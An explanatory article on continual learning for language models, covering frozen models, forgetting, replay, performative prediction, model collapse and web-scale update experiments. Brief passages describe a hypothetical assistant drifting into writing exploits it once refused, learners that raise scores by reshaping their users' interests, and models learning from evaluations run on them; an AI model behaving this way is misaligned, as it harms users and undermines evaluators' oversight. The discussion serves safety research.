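# Continual learning after deployment and the science of frozen models

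## Frozen models and models that keep learning

A large language model is a neural network that assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), given the text so far. A chatbot or coding assistant writes its answers by repeatedly drawing tokens from those probabilities. The network stores what it has learned in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. In nearly all current products, the developer fixes the weights before testing and releasing the model, and they stay the same however many people use it. Such a model is called a frozen model, and the practice can be called train-then-freeze.

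In continual learning, the alternative to freezing a model, a system learns from a stream of changing data. Each update persists, and the system should keep its earlier abilities. When the data come from the system's own use, the changes are called deployment-time updates. These are lasting changes to the weights, to a small set of added weights, or to stored memory. Most research on how neural networks learn covers a single training run that ends, so it is an open question how much of it applies to a system that keeps training.

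### The life of a frozen model

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Static Models*, a survey of continual learning for language models, divide the making of a model into pretraining, fine-tuning and alignment. In pretraining the network works through an enormous body of text and adjusts its weights to lower the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1, \dots, w_{t-1})$$

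where T is the number of tokens and P is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A token that the model thought had a one-in-two chance adds about 0.69 to the sum; a one-in-a-hundred token adds about 4.6. Research on this stage is largely research on this one number: how it falls during the run, and how its final value depends on the count of weights and the amount of text (the scaling laws).

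Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, chosen dataset, often instructions paired with good responses. The loss has the same form but now scores the response given the instruction, and researchers check whether the model follows instructions and does better on the target tasks. Alignment follows fine-tuning. In one common method, people compare answers, a second network learns to predict their preferences, and reinforcement learning trains the model towards answers that this network scores highly. The usual algorithm, PPO, compares an answer's probability under the updated model with its probability under the version that generated it, and removes the incentive to push further once that ratio leaves a narrow band around 1. This training text is called on-policy data because the model being trained generates it. Fine-tuning and alignment together make up post-training, where researchers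 study the model's conduct, including what it refuses, whom it flatters and whether it tells the truth.

After training, the developer freezes the model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy, and points out that the freezing step is easy to overlook. Evaluators run benchmarks and try to provoke bad behaviour, and the developer publishes the results in a model card. Interpretability researchers, who try to work out what the parts of a network do, also work mostly on frozen models. As an example of the timescale, Anthropic's model page *Claude Fable 5* lists training data up to January 2026, release on June 9, 2026 and retirement no sooner than June 9, 2027. By that last date, the newest training data will be more than sixteen months old.

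### Terms for learning that goes on

Chen and colleagues give the textbook definition of continual learning. There is a sequence of tasks 1 to T. Each task t has its own dataset D_t, and the inputs of any two tasks follow different distributions. The learner wants one set of weights θ that does well on all of them:

$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_t}\left[\mathcal{L}(f_\theta(x), y)\right]$$

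Continual learning differs from ordinary training on a larger dataset because the tasks arrive one after another. By the time the learner reaches the fifth task, the data for the first four may be gone or too expensive to go through again. Live use is messier still because, as *Teaching AI to learn* in the AI publication Transformer notes, information does not arrive in clearly marked batches.

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss of earlier abilities caused by training on something new. For example, an assistant might spend a month learning from Rust programmers and then fail Python exercises it used to pass. Plasticity is a network's ability to learn new things. The assistant has lost plasticity if it once needed a hundred examples to learn an unfamiliar library but, after many updates, can't learn another from ten thousand, even if it has forgotten nothing.

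Replay means mixing old training data into the new, say one of last year's Python files for every four new Rust files. It is the most direct protection against forgetting, but it requires storing the old data, which is awkward when the data are private. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment. A team that saves one on Friday can go back to it if Monday's model turns out worse. Continual pretraining resumes next-token training on new text, as when a developer takes a model trained on the web up to 2025 and trains it further on pages from 2026.

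An adapter is a small set of added weights that learns while the main weights stay fixed. The best-known kind, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), adds the product of two thin matrices, B and A, to a fixed weight matrix W, so the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. If B is 4,096 by 8 and A is 8 by 4,096, the adapter holds 65,536 numbers, or 0.4% as many. The developer can remove the adapter and recover the original model exactly. According to Chen and colleagues, however, keeping new knowledge in separate modules can weaken the transfer of skills between old and new tasks.

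Sources disagree somewhat about how serious forgetting is in today's large models. Stephanie Chan, in *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, considers it less of a problem than it was, because large models have more capacity and engineers can now use replay and LoRA. Transformer reports some evidence that larger language models may forget more. Both could be right, since a larger model can have more spare capacity and also more to forget.

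### Five assumptions and a coding assistant

Training a model and then freezing it lets researchers assume five things: the dataset is fixed, training has a known end, test data come from the same distribution as training data, checkpoints lie on one completed training path, and people use the same model that evaluators tested. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes an imaginary coding assistant named CodeBot. Suppose evaluators test two versions of CodeBot in January and programmers use them until June. One version is frozen, while the other updates its weights whenever a programmer accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

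Before January the two have the same history. Somebody collected a body of code, shuffled it and drew training batches from it, which is why theorists can treat the data as independent draws from one unchanging source. From January on the learning CodeBot has no such collection. Its data are the files that programmers open and their reactions to its suggestions, and it had a hand in both. If it starts to favour a certain web framework in February, more of the code it meets in March will use that framework. (Reinforcement learning in post-training already breaks the assumption of a fixed dataset, because the model writes its own training text. But there the developer still picks the prompts and the reward.)

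A pretraining run also has a last step, and engineers plan for it, usually by shrinking the learning rate (the size of each adjustment) as the end approaches. Terms like "final loss" and "fully trained" refer to that step. The learning CodeBot has no last step, and June is only the month in which somebody happened to examine it. Its engineers therefore face a choice that they wouldn't face with a run that stops. If they shrink the learning rate on the usual schedule, by May the model can hardly learn anything new, but if they keep the rate high, each week's data can change the weights substantially.

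The standard way to test a model is to hold back some of the collected data and score the model on it. The score predicts performance on new data of the same kind, but even for the frozen CodeBot, new data only approximately resembles the test data. For example, programmers ask it about a library that came out in March and is missing from its training data. This difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it now receives is called distribution shift, and fixing the failures it causes is one of the main reasons to want continual learning. However, the test is harder to interpret for the learning CodeBot. If its score on January's exam has dropped by June, it may have forgotten something, or it may have correctly stopped using outdated function calls.

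Researchers who study how abilities form save checkpoints during a training run and compare them. "Halfway through training" is meaningful because all the checkpoints lie on a single path of known length. CodeBot's January checkpoint was the end of such a path, but in the version that keeps learning, it is also the start of another whose length is unknown. That new path may also fork. If each customer has a separate adapter, the CodeBot at a bank and the CodeBot at a game studio both start from the January checkpoint but learn separately afterwards.

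The last assumption matters most in practice. When a model is frozen, the evaluator tests and reports on the same model M that people use. Users of the learning CodeBot get M in January, then M′, then M″, and the claim that evaluations expire is based on this difference. If CodeBot refused to write a certain exploit in January but wrote it in June in response to the same request, that would be behavioural drift, a change in what a system does on the same inputs as updates accumulate. The Initiative describes how this could happen if a model learned that users who push back on refusals usually have good reasons. This is a hypothetical scenario that nobody has observed in a real CodeBot.

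### What changes in a deployment-time update

Not every CodeBot that learns would break all five assumptions. Much depends on which part of the system changes.

| What changes | Example in CodeBot | Limit on the change | Readable? | Who gets it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nightly training on accepted and rejected suggestions | None built in | Barely | Usually all users |
| Adapter | One LoRA update per company | Few added numbers, but no limit on their size | Barely | That company |
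| Stored memory | A note that this team indents with tabs | What fits in the store and what the model looks up | Yes, if it is text | One user, a team or everyone |
| Context | Corrections earlier in the same session | The length of the context window | Yes | One session |
| Tools | A test script that CodeBot wrote in March and still runs | What the script can do | Yes, as code | Anyone with access to it |

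The last three columns follow distinctions in *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents. It calls updates unbounded if they can carry a system arbitrarily far from the checkpoint that evaluators examined. It also distinguishes readable updates from opaque ones and private updates from shared ones, and it treats all three distinctions as matters of degree. The essay considers updates that are both unbounded and opaque the worst combination. With such updates, nobody can read what the system learned or simply delete it. The essay sees a further risk when many copies share opaque memories.

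Some entries in the table need qualification. An adapter's small size limits how many numbers change, but even a small change can alter behaviour substantially. Chan cites a case in which training on a small body of web text was enough to turn OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20b from an assistant back into something like a plain text-completer. Memory is also not always readable, because some designs store it as the network's internal activations instead of sentences.

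Context is a borderline case. It disappears when the session ends, so it is not a deployment-time update unless the assistant writes a note for later sessions. *Prosaic Continual Learning* compares such notes to compaction, in which a model nearing the end of its context window summarises its work and continues from the summary. In both cases, the model compresses what it knows into text for a later instance. Tools are similar. A script that CodeBot keeps is in effect a stored memory that can be run, whereas a tool that the developer adds for everybody is closer to a new version of the product.

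People disagree about whether the text-based kinds count as continual learning. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for changes to the weights, because an operator can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, observe that the field today largely treats the problem as managing context. Samuel Knoche's *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* distinguishes what a model knows through its weights from what is in its context. In a frozen model, nothing moves from the context into the weights. This distinction matters a lot for the five assumptions. A CodeBot with frozen weights and a growing notebook still has a finished training run, a fixed dataset behind its weights and a clear sequence of checkpoints. But the system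 in use no longer matches the one evaluators tested in January, when the notebook was empty.

### What the leading laboratories do

As of late 2026, the leading laboratories' public documentation does not describe any frontier model that updates its weights from live use. The laboratories change their models by releasing new versions.

Anthropic is the most explicit, stating in *Model IDs and versioning* that each model ID refers to one fixed snapshot, that the company does not update the weights or configuration of an existing ID, and that an updated model gets a new ID. OpenAI's model page *GPT-6 Astra* offers snapshots that lock in a version so that its behaviour stays consistent, and lists fine-tuning by customers as unsupported. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* for ChatGPT also present new models as dated announcements. Google is slightly less strict, writing in its Gemini documentation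 that stable models "usually don't change".

A provider can change which model a name refers to. Google offers a "latest" alias, which it switches to a different model at each new release, with two weeks' notice by email. In July 2026, the name gpt-5.6 referred to the model GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *Changelog*. A programmer who calls the same alias in January and June may therefore reach two different models, both frozen.

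Even a pinned model can behave differently from one month to the next. Anthropic warns that the systems around the weights, such as the request router, the safety classifiers and the code that samples tokens, do change and occasionally cause small differences in behaviour. Outsiders cannot inspect the weights behind a commercial service, so they have to trust the developer about most of this. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative complains that developers disclose little about how often they make updates.

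Among the large laboratories, xAI comes closest to an exception with Grok 4.20. AIgazine, a news site, describes a weekly cycle in which xAI deploys the model, collects user feedback, trains on it and runs comparison tests before the next release. The evidence is thin, because this account is secondhand and has no technical documentation behind it. Google Cloud's *Grok 4.20* page also lists the reasoning model as an ordinary named version with a release date of April 14, 2026. Even if AIgazine is right, xAI would still be training a model and then freezing it, but on a weekly schedule. Cursor, which makes a code editor, has retrained its coding model on users' sessions even more frequently, as often as every few hours.

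## Theory of models that change their own data

A test score predicts how a model will do in use because of a short argument in probability. Suppose an evaluator draws n test cases independently from a distribution D and scores one fixed model on each, with losses between 0 and 1. Let R be the model's average loss over the whole of D, and R̂ its average on the n cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance of a misleading test:

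$$P(|\hat R - R| > t) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}$$

With 10,000 cases, the chance that the test result is off by more than 0.02 is below 0.07%. Guarantees based on a model's own training data are looser, because training fits the model to those cases. They also require independent draws from a single distribution D.

All this only shows that R̂ is close to R. People care about R because they expect the next user's case to come from D too, and that expectation fails when a model influences its own data. Suppose engineers train a March version of the learning CodeBot on some of February's logs and test it on the rest. The test correctly measures the March version on data that February's version helped to produce. But once programmers switch to the March version, they accept different suggestions and write different code, and nobody has sampled that new distribution yet. Dependence between rounds is a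 smaller problem, because versions of Hoeffding's inequality exist for sequences in which each draw depends on earlier ones, though they only cover distributions the system has already passed through.

### Performative prediction

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, replace the fixed D with a function D(θ), the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with weights θ. Their example is a bank that judges an applicant risky and therefore charges a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. The quantity to minimise becomes the performative risk:

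$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

Here θ appears twice, once in the loss and once in the data. Retraining deals only with the loss. It takes the data that the current model produced and finds the best weights for them:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z\sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if it is the best model for the data it causes, so that retraining on that data returns the same weights. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower loss on the data which that other model would cause. A coin example from the same paper shows that the two can differ. The coin lands heads with probability ½ + μx + εθx, where x is a visible feature equal to +1 or −1, and the model predicts ½ + θx. When μ = 0.2, ε = 0.2 and x = +1, the stable model predicts a 75% chance of heads, and the coin lands heads 75%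 of the time. The optimal model predicts 83%, and the coin lands heads 77% of the time. The optimal model's forecasts are wrong on average, but its squared loss is lower (0.183 against 0.188) because its exaggerated forecasts push the coin further from 50:50 and make it easier to predict.

Whether retraining ever settles depends on three numbers. The sensitivity ε limits how far the data move when the weights move:

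$$W_1(D(\theta), D(\theta')) \le \varepsilon\,\lVert\theta-\theta'\rVert$$

W₁ is the earth mover's distance, the least average distance that probability must move to turn one distribution into the other. The smoothness β limits how fast the gradient of the loss changes as the weights or data change. The strong convexity γ is the least upward curvature of the loss in any direction. If γ is above zero, the loss has a single lowest point.

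Perdomo and colleagues prove that one round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most εβ/γ. Roughly, if two models are a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the gradients differ by at most βεd, and the minimum of a loss with curvature γ moves by at most βεd/γ. When ε < γ/β, εβ/γ is below 1, so repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model. Every stable model also lies within 2Lε/γ of every optimal one, where L is the maximum rate at which the loss can change with the data.

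In the simplest case, the data are z ~ N(1 + εθ, 1), a bell curve whose mean depends on the deployed prediction θ, and the loss is (z − θ)². The best prediction is the mean, so retraining gives θ(t+1) = 1 + εθ(t). Both γ and β equal 2, so the threshold is ε = 1.

| Retraining round | θ with ε = 0.5 | θ with ε = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 3.64 |
| 5 | 1.94 | 7.44 |
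| 10 | 2.00 | 25.96 |

With ε = 0.5, the prediction approaches 2, and so does the mean of the data. With ε = 1.2, a stable point exists at −5, but each retraining moves the model further from it. Testing the tenth model on data collected before its release would give a loss of 1, the best possible. After release, the mean of the data moves to 32.15 and the loss rises to about 39.

Dropping any one of the theorem's conditions allows a counterexample. For example, if the loss is convex but flat in places, retraining can alternate between the parameter values 1 and −1 forever, however small ε is. Perdomo and colleagues also simulated loan applicants who adjust their features to get better scores from a credit-scoring model, starting from data on 18,357 people. Retraining settled within a few rounds when ε was small but failed to settle when it was large.

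### Where large networks depart from the theorem

A large network's loss is not convex, so it can't be strongly convex. Swapping two neurons in a layer, together with their incoming and outgoing weights, gives a different point in weight space that computes exactly the same function. The loss therefore has a huge number of equally good minima instead of the single one a strongly convex loss would have. No positive γ exists, so the condition ε < γ/β can't hold.

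The same swap makes ε awkward to use, since it changes the weights a lot without changing the data. *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks* (2023) avoids this problem by making the distribution depend on the model's predictions instead of its weights. Other assumptions are harder to repair. The original framework assumes that deploying the same model twice produces the same data, but programmers who have used CodeBot for six months have picked up habits from it. The framework also assumes that the data change gradually with the model, but *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes sudden jumps as common in practice. A slight change in a score can, for instance, decide which of two suggestions a programmer sees first. When retraining uses finite samples, the number of samples the proof requires grows exponentially with the dimension of the data,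 which makes the requirement impossible to meet in practice for text.

So the theorem can't guarantee that any language model will converge. Such models may still converge, because conditions that guarantee convergence may be stricter than necessary. In the credit simulation, single-step gradient updates converged for small ε even though none of the tested values met the theoretical cutoff for that method. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) identifies strong feedback as a case the original analysis doesn't cover.

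One of the framework's originators has since approached strong feedback differently. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that an outcome has a part that doesn't depend on the model, such as the quality of a video, plus a part proportional to the model's own prediction. The analysis works with predictions, so convexity in the weights doesn't come into it, although each retraining must still find the best possible predictor from unlimited data. Adding a penalty λθ² to the loss changes the worked example to

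$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{1+\varepsilon\,\theta_t}{1+\lambda}$$

which converges whenever ε is positive and below 1 + λ. With ε = 1.2 and λ = 2.4, the prediction settles at about 0.45. It is still wrong, since the data then have a mean of about 1.55, but it no longer runs away. With many items and the same feedback on each, the predictions end up on the wrong scale but rank the items correctly. If a click depends 90% on where the platform displays an item and 10% on the item's quality, then, with the penalty, the ranking eventually follows quality.

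The most useful result for an operator may be that two retrainings are enough to measure the feedback. In the table above, for ε = 1.2, the first step is 1 and the second is 1.2, and the second divided by the first is ε. This works only while nothing else is changing the data. Knowing the strength of the feedback would also help with estimating uncertainty, because *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026) finds that the same constant determines whether retraining converges and whether a model can attach valid uncertainty ranges to its predictions.

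### Learners that gain by changing their users

In the coin example, the best-scoring model makes the world easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when a learner will discover such a strategy. Auto-induced distribution shift is a change in a learner's inputs caused by its own behaviour. The change can be welcome, as when a collision alarm leads to fewer near-collisions, or unwelcome, as when a news recommender raises its accuracy by driving away the readers whose clicks are hard to predict.

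Krueger and colleagues distinguish an incentive that is present, where the behaviour would raise the score, from one that is revealed, where the learner would come to act on it given enough capacity and training. Their simplest test has no inputs and two random targets, each with mean zero. The best prediction for the current step is zero for both. But predicting more than 0.5 for the second target removes the randomness from the first at the next step, so a learner can improve its later score by accepting a worse one now. Ordinary gradient descent did not exploit this, because each update depends only on the current loss.

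Adding population-based training changed the result. This method runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. Large populations often learned to exploit the shift, even though the loss function was the same. Learners that improved their own future data scored better, so they were copied. Selection across learners was not the only cause. In a second test, built on the prisoner's dilemma, a standard reinforcement learning method (Q-learning) set to maximize only immediate reward still settled on the long-term strategy in three of five runs.

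The next experiment simulated a news site in which showing an article increases a reader's interest in its topic, and readers who dislike what they see visit less. Population-based training improved accuracy, but it also changed readers' interests more and the mix of readers faster. Only learners that were more than 60% accurate produced this extra shift. Rotating learners among separate copies of the environment, so that none could benefit from its own earlier influence, mostly fixed the problem in the two small tests but did not work well on the news site.

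These are toy environments with the shift built in, so they can't show how common the problem is in deployed systems, although engineers have seen reward exploits in production. But if a company trained several variants of a learning assistant on live data and kept whichever got the best user ratings after a month, it would be selecting among learners in much the same way. Chan expects continual learning to make auto-induced shift worse, and adds that a changing model can learn from the evaluations repeatedly run on it.

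### Training on a model's own output

CodeBot will have written some of the code it learns from in June. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) studies an extreme version, in which each generation of a model trains on text from the one before. Problems arise mainly because each generation sees only a finite sample. Suppose one training example in 1,000 uses some rare construction, and the next generation trains on 1,000 generated examples. The construction has a 37% chance of appearing in none of them, in which case no later generation can recover it. Shumailov and colleagues prove that when a program repeatedly fits a bell curve to samples from its previous fit, the variance shrinks to zero while the expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit.

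Shumailov and colleagues got less dramatic results with a language model. They fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small open model from Meta, on Wikipedia text and then on successive generations of its own output. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) note in *Position* that in the 2023 version of this experiment, perplexity (the exponential of the average loss) rose, fell back and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's. When Shumailov and colleagues kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance fell only slightly.

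Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing a model's training data with generated data and adding generated data to what was already there. They trained language models of 9 to 125 million weights on a collection of simple children's stories, used each model to generate a new collection of the same size, and trained a fresh model on the resulting dataset. Test loss rose with each generation when the new stories replaced the old, but stayed level or fell when the stories accumulated. Dataset size explained only part of the difference, since models still got worse, though more slowly, when the collection grew but contained only generated stories. Image models were a partial exception, because their test error continued to rise slowly even when data accumulated.

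For linear regression they have exact formulas. With replacement, squared test error after n generations is n times its first value. With accumulation, it is multiplied by

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6} \approx 1.64$$

When data accumulate, the i-th batch makes up only 1/i of the total, so its noise is weighted by 1/i² in the squared error. After 100 generations, the error has grown 1.6-fold with accumulation and 100-fold when each new batch replaces the old data.

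Later results are less consistent than this contrast suggests. *Screening Collapse under Recursive Synthetic Data* (2026) cites a proof that accumulation prevents collapse only under regularity conditions. *Context Collapse* (2026) reports that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving with more data. In experiments with image-style diffusion models, *Quantifying Error Propagation and Model Collapse in Diffusion Models* (2026) finds that the learned distribution remains stable when 90% of each round's data are fresh. Part of the disagreement is over the definition of collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the accumulation study, count eight definitions in 28 papers. A model that stops improving with more data has collapsed under one definition but not under another, which requires error to grow without limit.

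A deployed model that keeps learning continues from its latest weights on its latest data. Neither replacement nor accumulation quite describes this, because both restart training from random weights. Schaeffer and colleagues set this case aside as unrealistic because, in early 2025, they knew of no frontier model trained that way, but it is the relevant case for continual learning. In the main analysis they discuss, this kind of training is stable if the first model is good enough and the share of real data stays above some minimum.

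Hardt calculates that if each round trains on 10% fresh human text and 90% output from the latest model, the gap between the model and the human distribution shrinks by 10% per round and halves in seven rounds. If the developer instead keeps all data from earlier rounds, each fresh batch makes up a smaller share of the pool. Halving the gap then takes about 1,500 rounds, assuming that human text is still 10% of each round's additions and that the starting pool is as large as one round's additions. This calculation leaves out sampling noise, which accumulation is good at reducing. A large archive therefore protects a model from random errors but slows the correction of existing ones.

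### Random and directed drift

If each of n updates moves a model's weights a distance δ, the model's final distance from its starting point depends on the directions of the updates. Updates in independent directions partly cancel and leave the model about √n·δ away, while updates in the same direction leave it n·δ away. After a year of daily updates, these distances are about 19δ and 365δ, respectively.

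Real updates will probably lie somewhere in between. Let c be the average cosine of the angle between two updates, which is 0 for unrelated directions and 1 for identical ones. The total distance is then

$$\delta\sqrt{n + n(n-1)c}$$

With c = 0.01, the year of daily updates gives 41δ, about twice the random figure. With hourly updates it gives 881δ instead of 94δ. A shared tendency too weak to notice in any two updates comes to dominate after about 1/c of them. (Distance in weight space is only a rough guide to behaviour, since a short move in one direction can matter more than a long one in another.)

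Both kinds of drift appear in the results above. Schaeffer and colleagues point out that in the bell-curve theorem, the distance from the original grows because the mean takes a random walk, while the vanishing variance adds only a bounded amount. Linear regression with replacement is also a random walk, so its squared error grows like n and its distance like √n. In the runaway case with ε = 1.2, drift grows faster than either formula gives, because the steps all point the same way and each is larger than the last.

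Accumulation protects much better against random errors than against systematic ones. If every generation of the regression model made the same error b, instead of independent errors with mean zero, generation i would add b/i to the total error. That total has no upper limit, although it grows slowly and reaches only 5.2b after 100 generations. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) similarly finds that biased estimation speeds up collapse. There are many reasons to expect bias in deployment data. For example, if programmers tend to accept short suggestions, every night's training pushes CodeBot towards short suggestions.

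Replay and fresh outside data limit drift by pulling the model back. If each round removes 10% of the accumulated distance before adding a new step of size δ, random drift levels off at about 2.3δ and directed drift at 10δ. But if replay pulls the model towards its January version, each round also removes 10% of any useful change since January.

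## Experiments that update a language model over years of web data

A developer whose model has gone out of date can retrain it from scratch on old and new text, or continue training the existing model on the new text. Retraining mixes all the text in one run, so the new does not overwrite the old, but it requires the full training compute each time. Updating the existing model takes much less compute but can cause forgetting. Several experiments have measured how much an updated model forgets and how much old text must be replayed during training to prevent this.

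Web text changes enough from year to year to affect how well a model predicts it. Thomas, Block and Goldblum (2026), in *LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem*, trained a separate small model on each year of three web collections and tested every model on every year. Loss rose steadily with the gap between training and test years, and rose more when the test text was newer than the training text than when it was older. Some of the change comes from how people collect the text. The mix of topics shifted most sharply in 2017, when Common Crawl, the free web archive behind all three collections, began to cover many more sites.

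### One large update

Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, showed that a single large update can match retraining. They trained a model with 405 million weights on 300 billion tokens of the Pile, an English collection, and then on 200 billion tokens of German web text. *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2023) had already tested raising a finished model's learning rate again after it had been lowered during training. Ibrahim and colleagues raised it to its original peak and then lowered it again. The model learned German well, but its loss on the Pile rose from 2.17 to 3.56, so its perplexity on English quadrupled.

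Replay fixed most of this. Replacing a quarter of the German text with text from the Pile brought the English loss down to 2.33 and raised the German loss only from 1.11 to 1.16. A model trained from scratch on both collections had the same average loss, 1.75. When the new text was a more recent English collection, 5% replay was enough to bring the loss within 0.02 of a retrained model's, for both the small model and one with 10 billion weights.

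In most of these experiments, the model switches once from one huge, shuffled dataset to another. A model that keeps up with the web would instead get many small updates in chronological order. Forgetting that is too slight to notice after one update could add up over a hundred.

### 113 monthly updates

*TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) trains language models on a sequence of 114 dumps from the Common Crawl web archive, dated May 2013 to July 2024. Each dump is a fresh sample of the web, and the model sees one at a time. It first trains on 110 billion tokens from May 2013, and the remaining tokens are split equally among the 113 later dumps. The larger runs use 440 billion tokens in total, so each update has about 2.9 billion. There are over 150 experiments, with models of 1 billion and 3 billion weights.

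For comparison, they trained seven models from scratch, with cutoffs roughly two years apart, each on all the months of data up to its cutoff. At any date, the updated model is compared with the latest of these seven available by then. Because some months' text is easier to predict than others', every score is the model's loss on a month minus the loss of the last retrained model, from July 2024, on the same month. A score of 0.08 means that perplexity is about 8% higher than that model's.

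Li and colleagues first compared four learning-rate schedules. The simplest repeats the same cycle every month, raising the rate to a fixed peak and then shrinking it. The second lowers the peak from month to month, so that late updates change the weights very little. The third lets the rate fall slowly over the whole run, in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps, with a short cooldown at the end of each month. The last, Schedule-Free, needs no planned decay because it averages the weights from successive steps. The best fixed peak was one-thirtieth of the peak in the initial training, contrary to the advice from the two-dataset experiments. They suspect this is because their updates are smaller and more frequent.

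They also tried two penalties that discourage change. Learning without Forgetting (LwF) penalises differences between the outputs of the new model and those of last month's model. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) penalises changes to the weights themselves:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LwF}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(p_{\text{old}}\,\|\,p_\theta) \qquad\quad \mathcal{L}_{\text{EWC}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{new}} + \lambda\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^{\text{old}})^2$$

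KL measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are. F_i estimates how much performance on older months depends on weight i, so EWC lets unimportant weights change freely. λ sets the strength of each penalty.

### The replay budget

The replay rules divide each month's tokens between the new month and all the earlier ones, which get equal shares. One rule always gives half to the new month. The other gives it 1/t, where t is the number of months so far, so that every month gets the same amount in each update. This sounds fair, but it works out badly over 114 months:

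| In a 440-billion-token run | Half to the new month | 1/t to the new month |
|---|---|---|
| New month's tokens when t = 10 | 1.46 billion | 292 million |
| New month's tokens when t = 114 | 1.46 billion | 26 million |
| Each older month's tokens when t = 114 | 13 million | 26 million |
| Second month's tokens over the whole run | 7.8 billion | 12.6 billion |
| Last month's tokens over the whole run | 1.46 billion | 26 million |

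Under the 1/t rule, text from the last month makes up 0.9% of that month's update. Later updates all replay text from the second month, so by the end the model has trained on nearly 500 times as much text from the second month as from the last. If half of each update is text from the new month, that ratio is about five.

The results for the 3-billion-weight model show the cost:

| Method (440 billion tokens unless noted) | Loss on older months | Loss on the current month |
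|---|---|---|
| No replay, same peak rate each month | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| No replay, falling peak rate | 0.058 | −0.002 |
| LwF | 0.082 | −0.011 |
| EWC | 0.055 | 0.011 |
| Replay, 1/t to the new month | 0.001 | 0.044 |
| Replay, half to the new month | 0.007 | 0.007 |
| Replay, half to the new month, falling peak rate | −0.002 | 0.016 |
| Seven retrained models (1.16 trillion tokens) | −0.003 | 0.037 |

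LwF made no difference at its best strength, and stronger settings made everything worse. EWC reduced forgetting by about a third, but the model learned less from each new month. Both penalties tie the model only to last month's version, so changes in the same direction can still add up over time. Replay trains the model again on text from every earlier month, so it can correct losses that built up over years.

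In the 220-billion-token runs, using 10% of each update to replay old months cut the excess loss on those months from 0.072 to 0.039 and raised the loss on the current month by only 0.002. Going from 50% to 90% replay barely reduced the loss on old months and made the current month clearly worse. Smaller models forgot slightly more (the 1-billion-weight model had an excess loss of 0.079 without replay), but replay affected forgetting far more than model size did.

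### Is updating really cheaper?

In TiC-LM's main result, combining half replay with a falling peak learning rate roughly matched the retrained series on older months and beat it on current ones, using 2.6 times less compute. Updating has this advantage for developers who always need a recent model. The retrained series' 1.16 trillion tokens cover seven retrainings. The July 2024 model alone took 220 billion, half as many as the updated model, so a developer who wanted only that model would do better to train it from scratch. The retrained series also scores worse on current text partly because its latest model can be two years old. When an updated model and a retrained one have seen the same number of tokens, the retrained one still has a lower loss on older months.

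Retraining also did slightly better on standard benchmarks. On a set of 22 tasks, the July 2024 retrained model scored 50.6, while the best updated model in the larger runs scored 50.1.

### Where old text helps and where it hurts

How much replay is best depends on the subject. The next table gives the loss on the current version of several kinds of text, again relative to the July 2024 retrained model:

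| Test text | No replay | Replay, half new | Replay, 1/t new | Retrained series |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyTorch documentation | −0.002 | 0.032 | 0.119 | 0.057 |
| Stack Overflow answers | 0.045 | 0.065 | 0.087 | 0.056 |
| Changed passages in Wikipedia | 0.026 | 0.029 | 0.038 | 0.035 |
| NumPy documentation | 0.070 | 0.038 | 0.038 | 0.008 |
| Mathematics answers | 0.030 | −0.008 | −0.025 | −0.028 |

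PyTorch, a library for training neural networks, came out in 2016. Pages crawled before then cannot mention it, so replaying them to teach a model PyTorch wastes part of the training budget. NumPy, a library for numerical computing, is much older and features most in the early dumps. Models trained without replay improved on NumPy until 2016 and then got worse through 2024. Mathematics changes slowly, and the dumps from before 2016 were the most useful for it. No single replay ratio is best for an assistant that answers questions about both algebra and PyTorch. Li and colleagues recommend a ratio of about half to avoid doing very badly on any subject.

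Other studies arrive at different replay ratios because they address different questions. *Revisiting Replay and Gradient Alignment for Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models* (2025) trained models on one language after another and found that 25% replay is a better use of compute than a larger model, but 50% is not.

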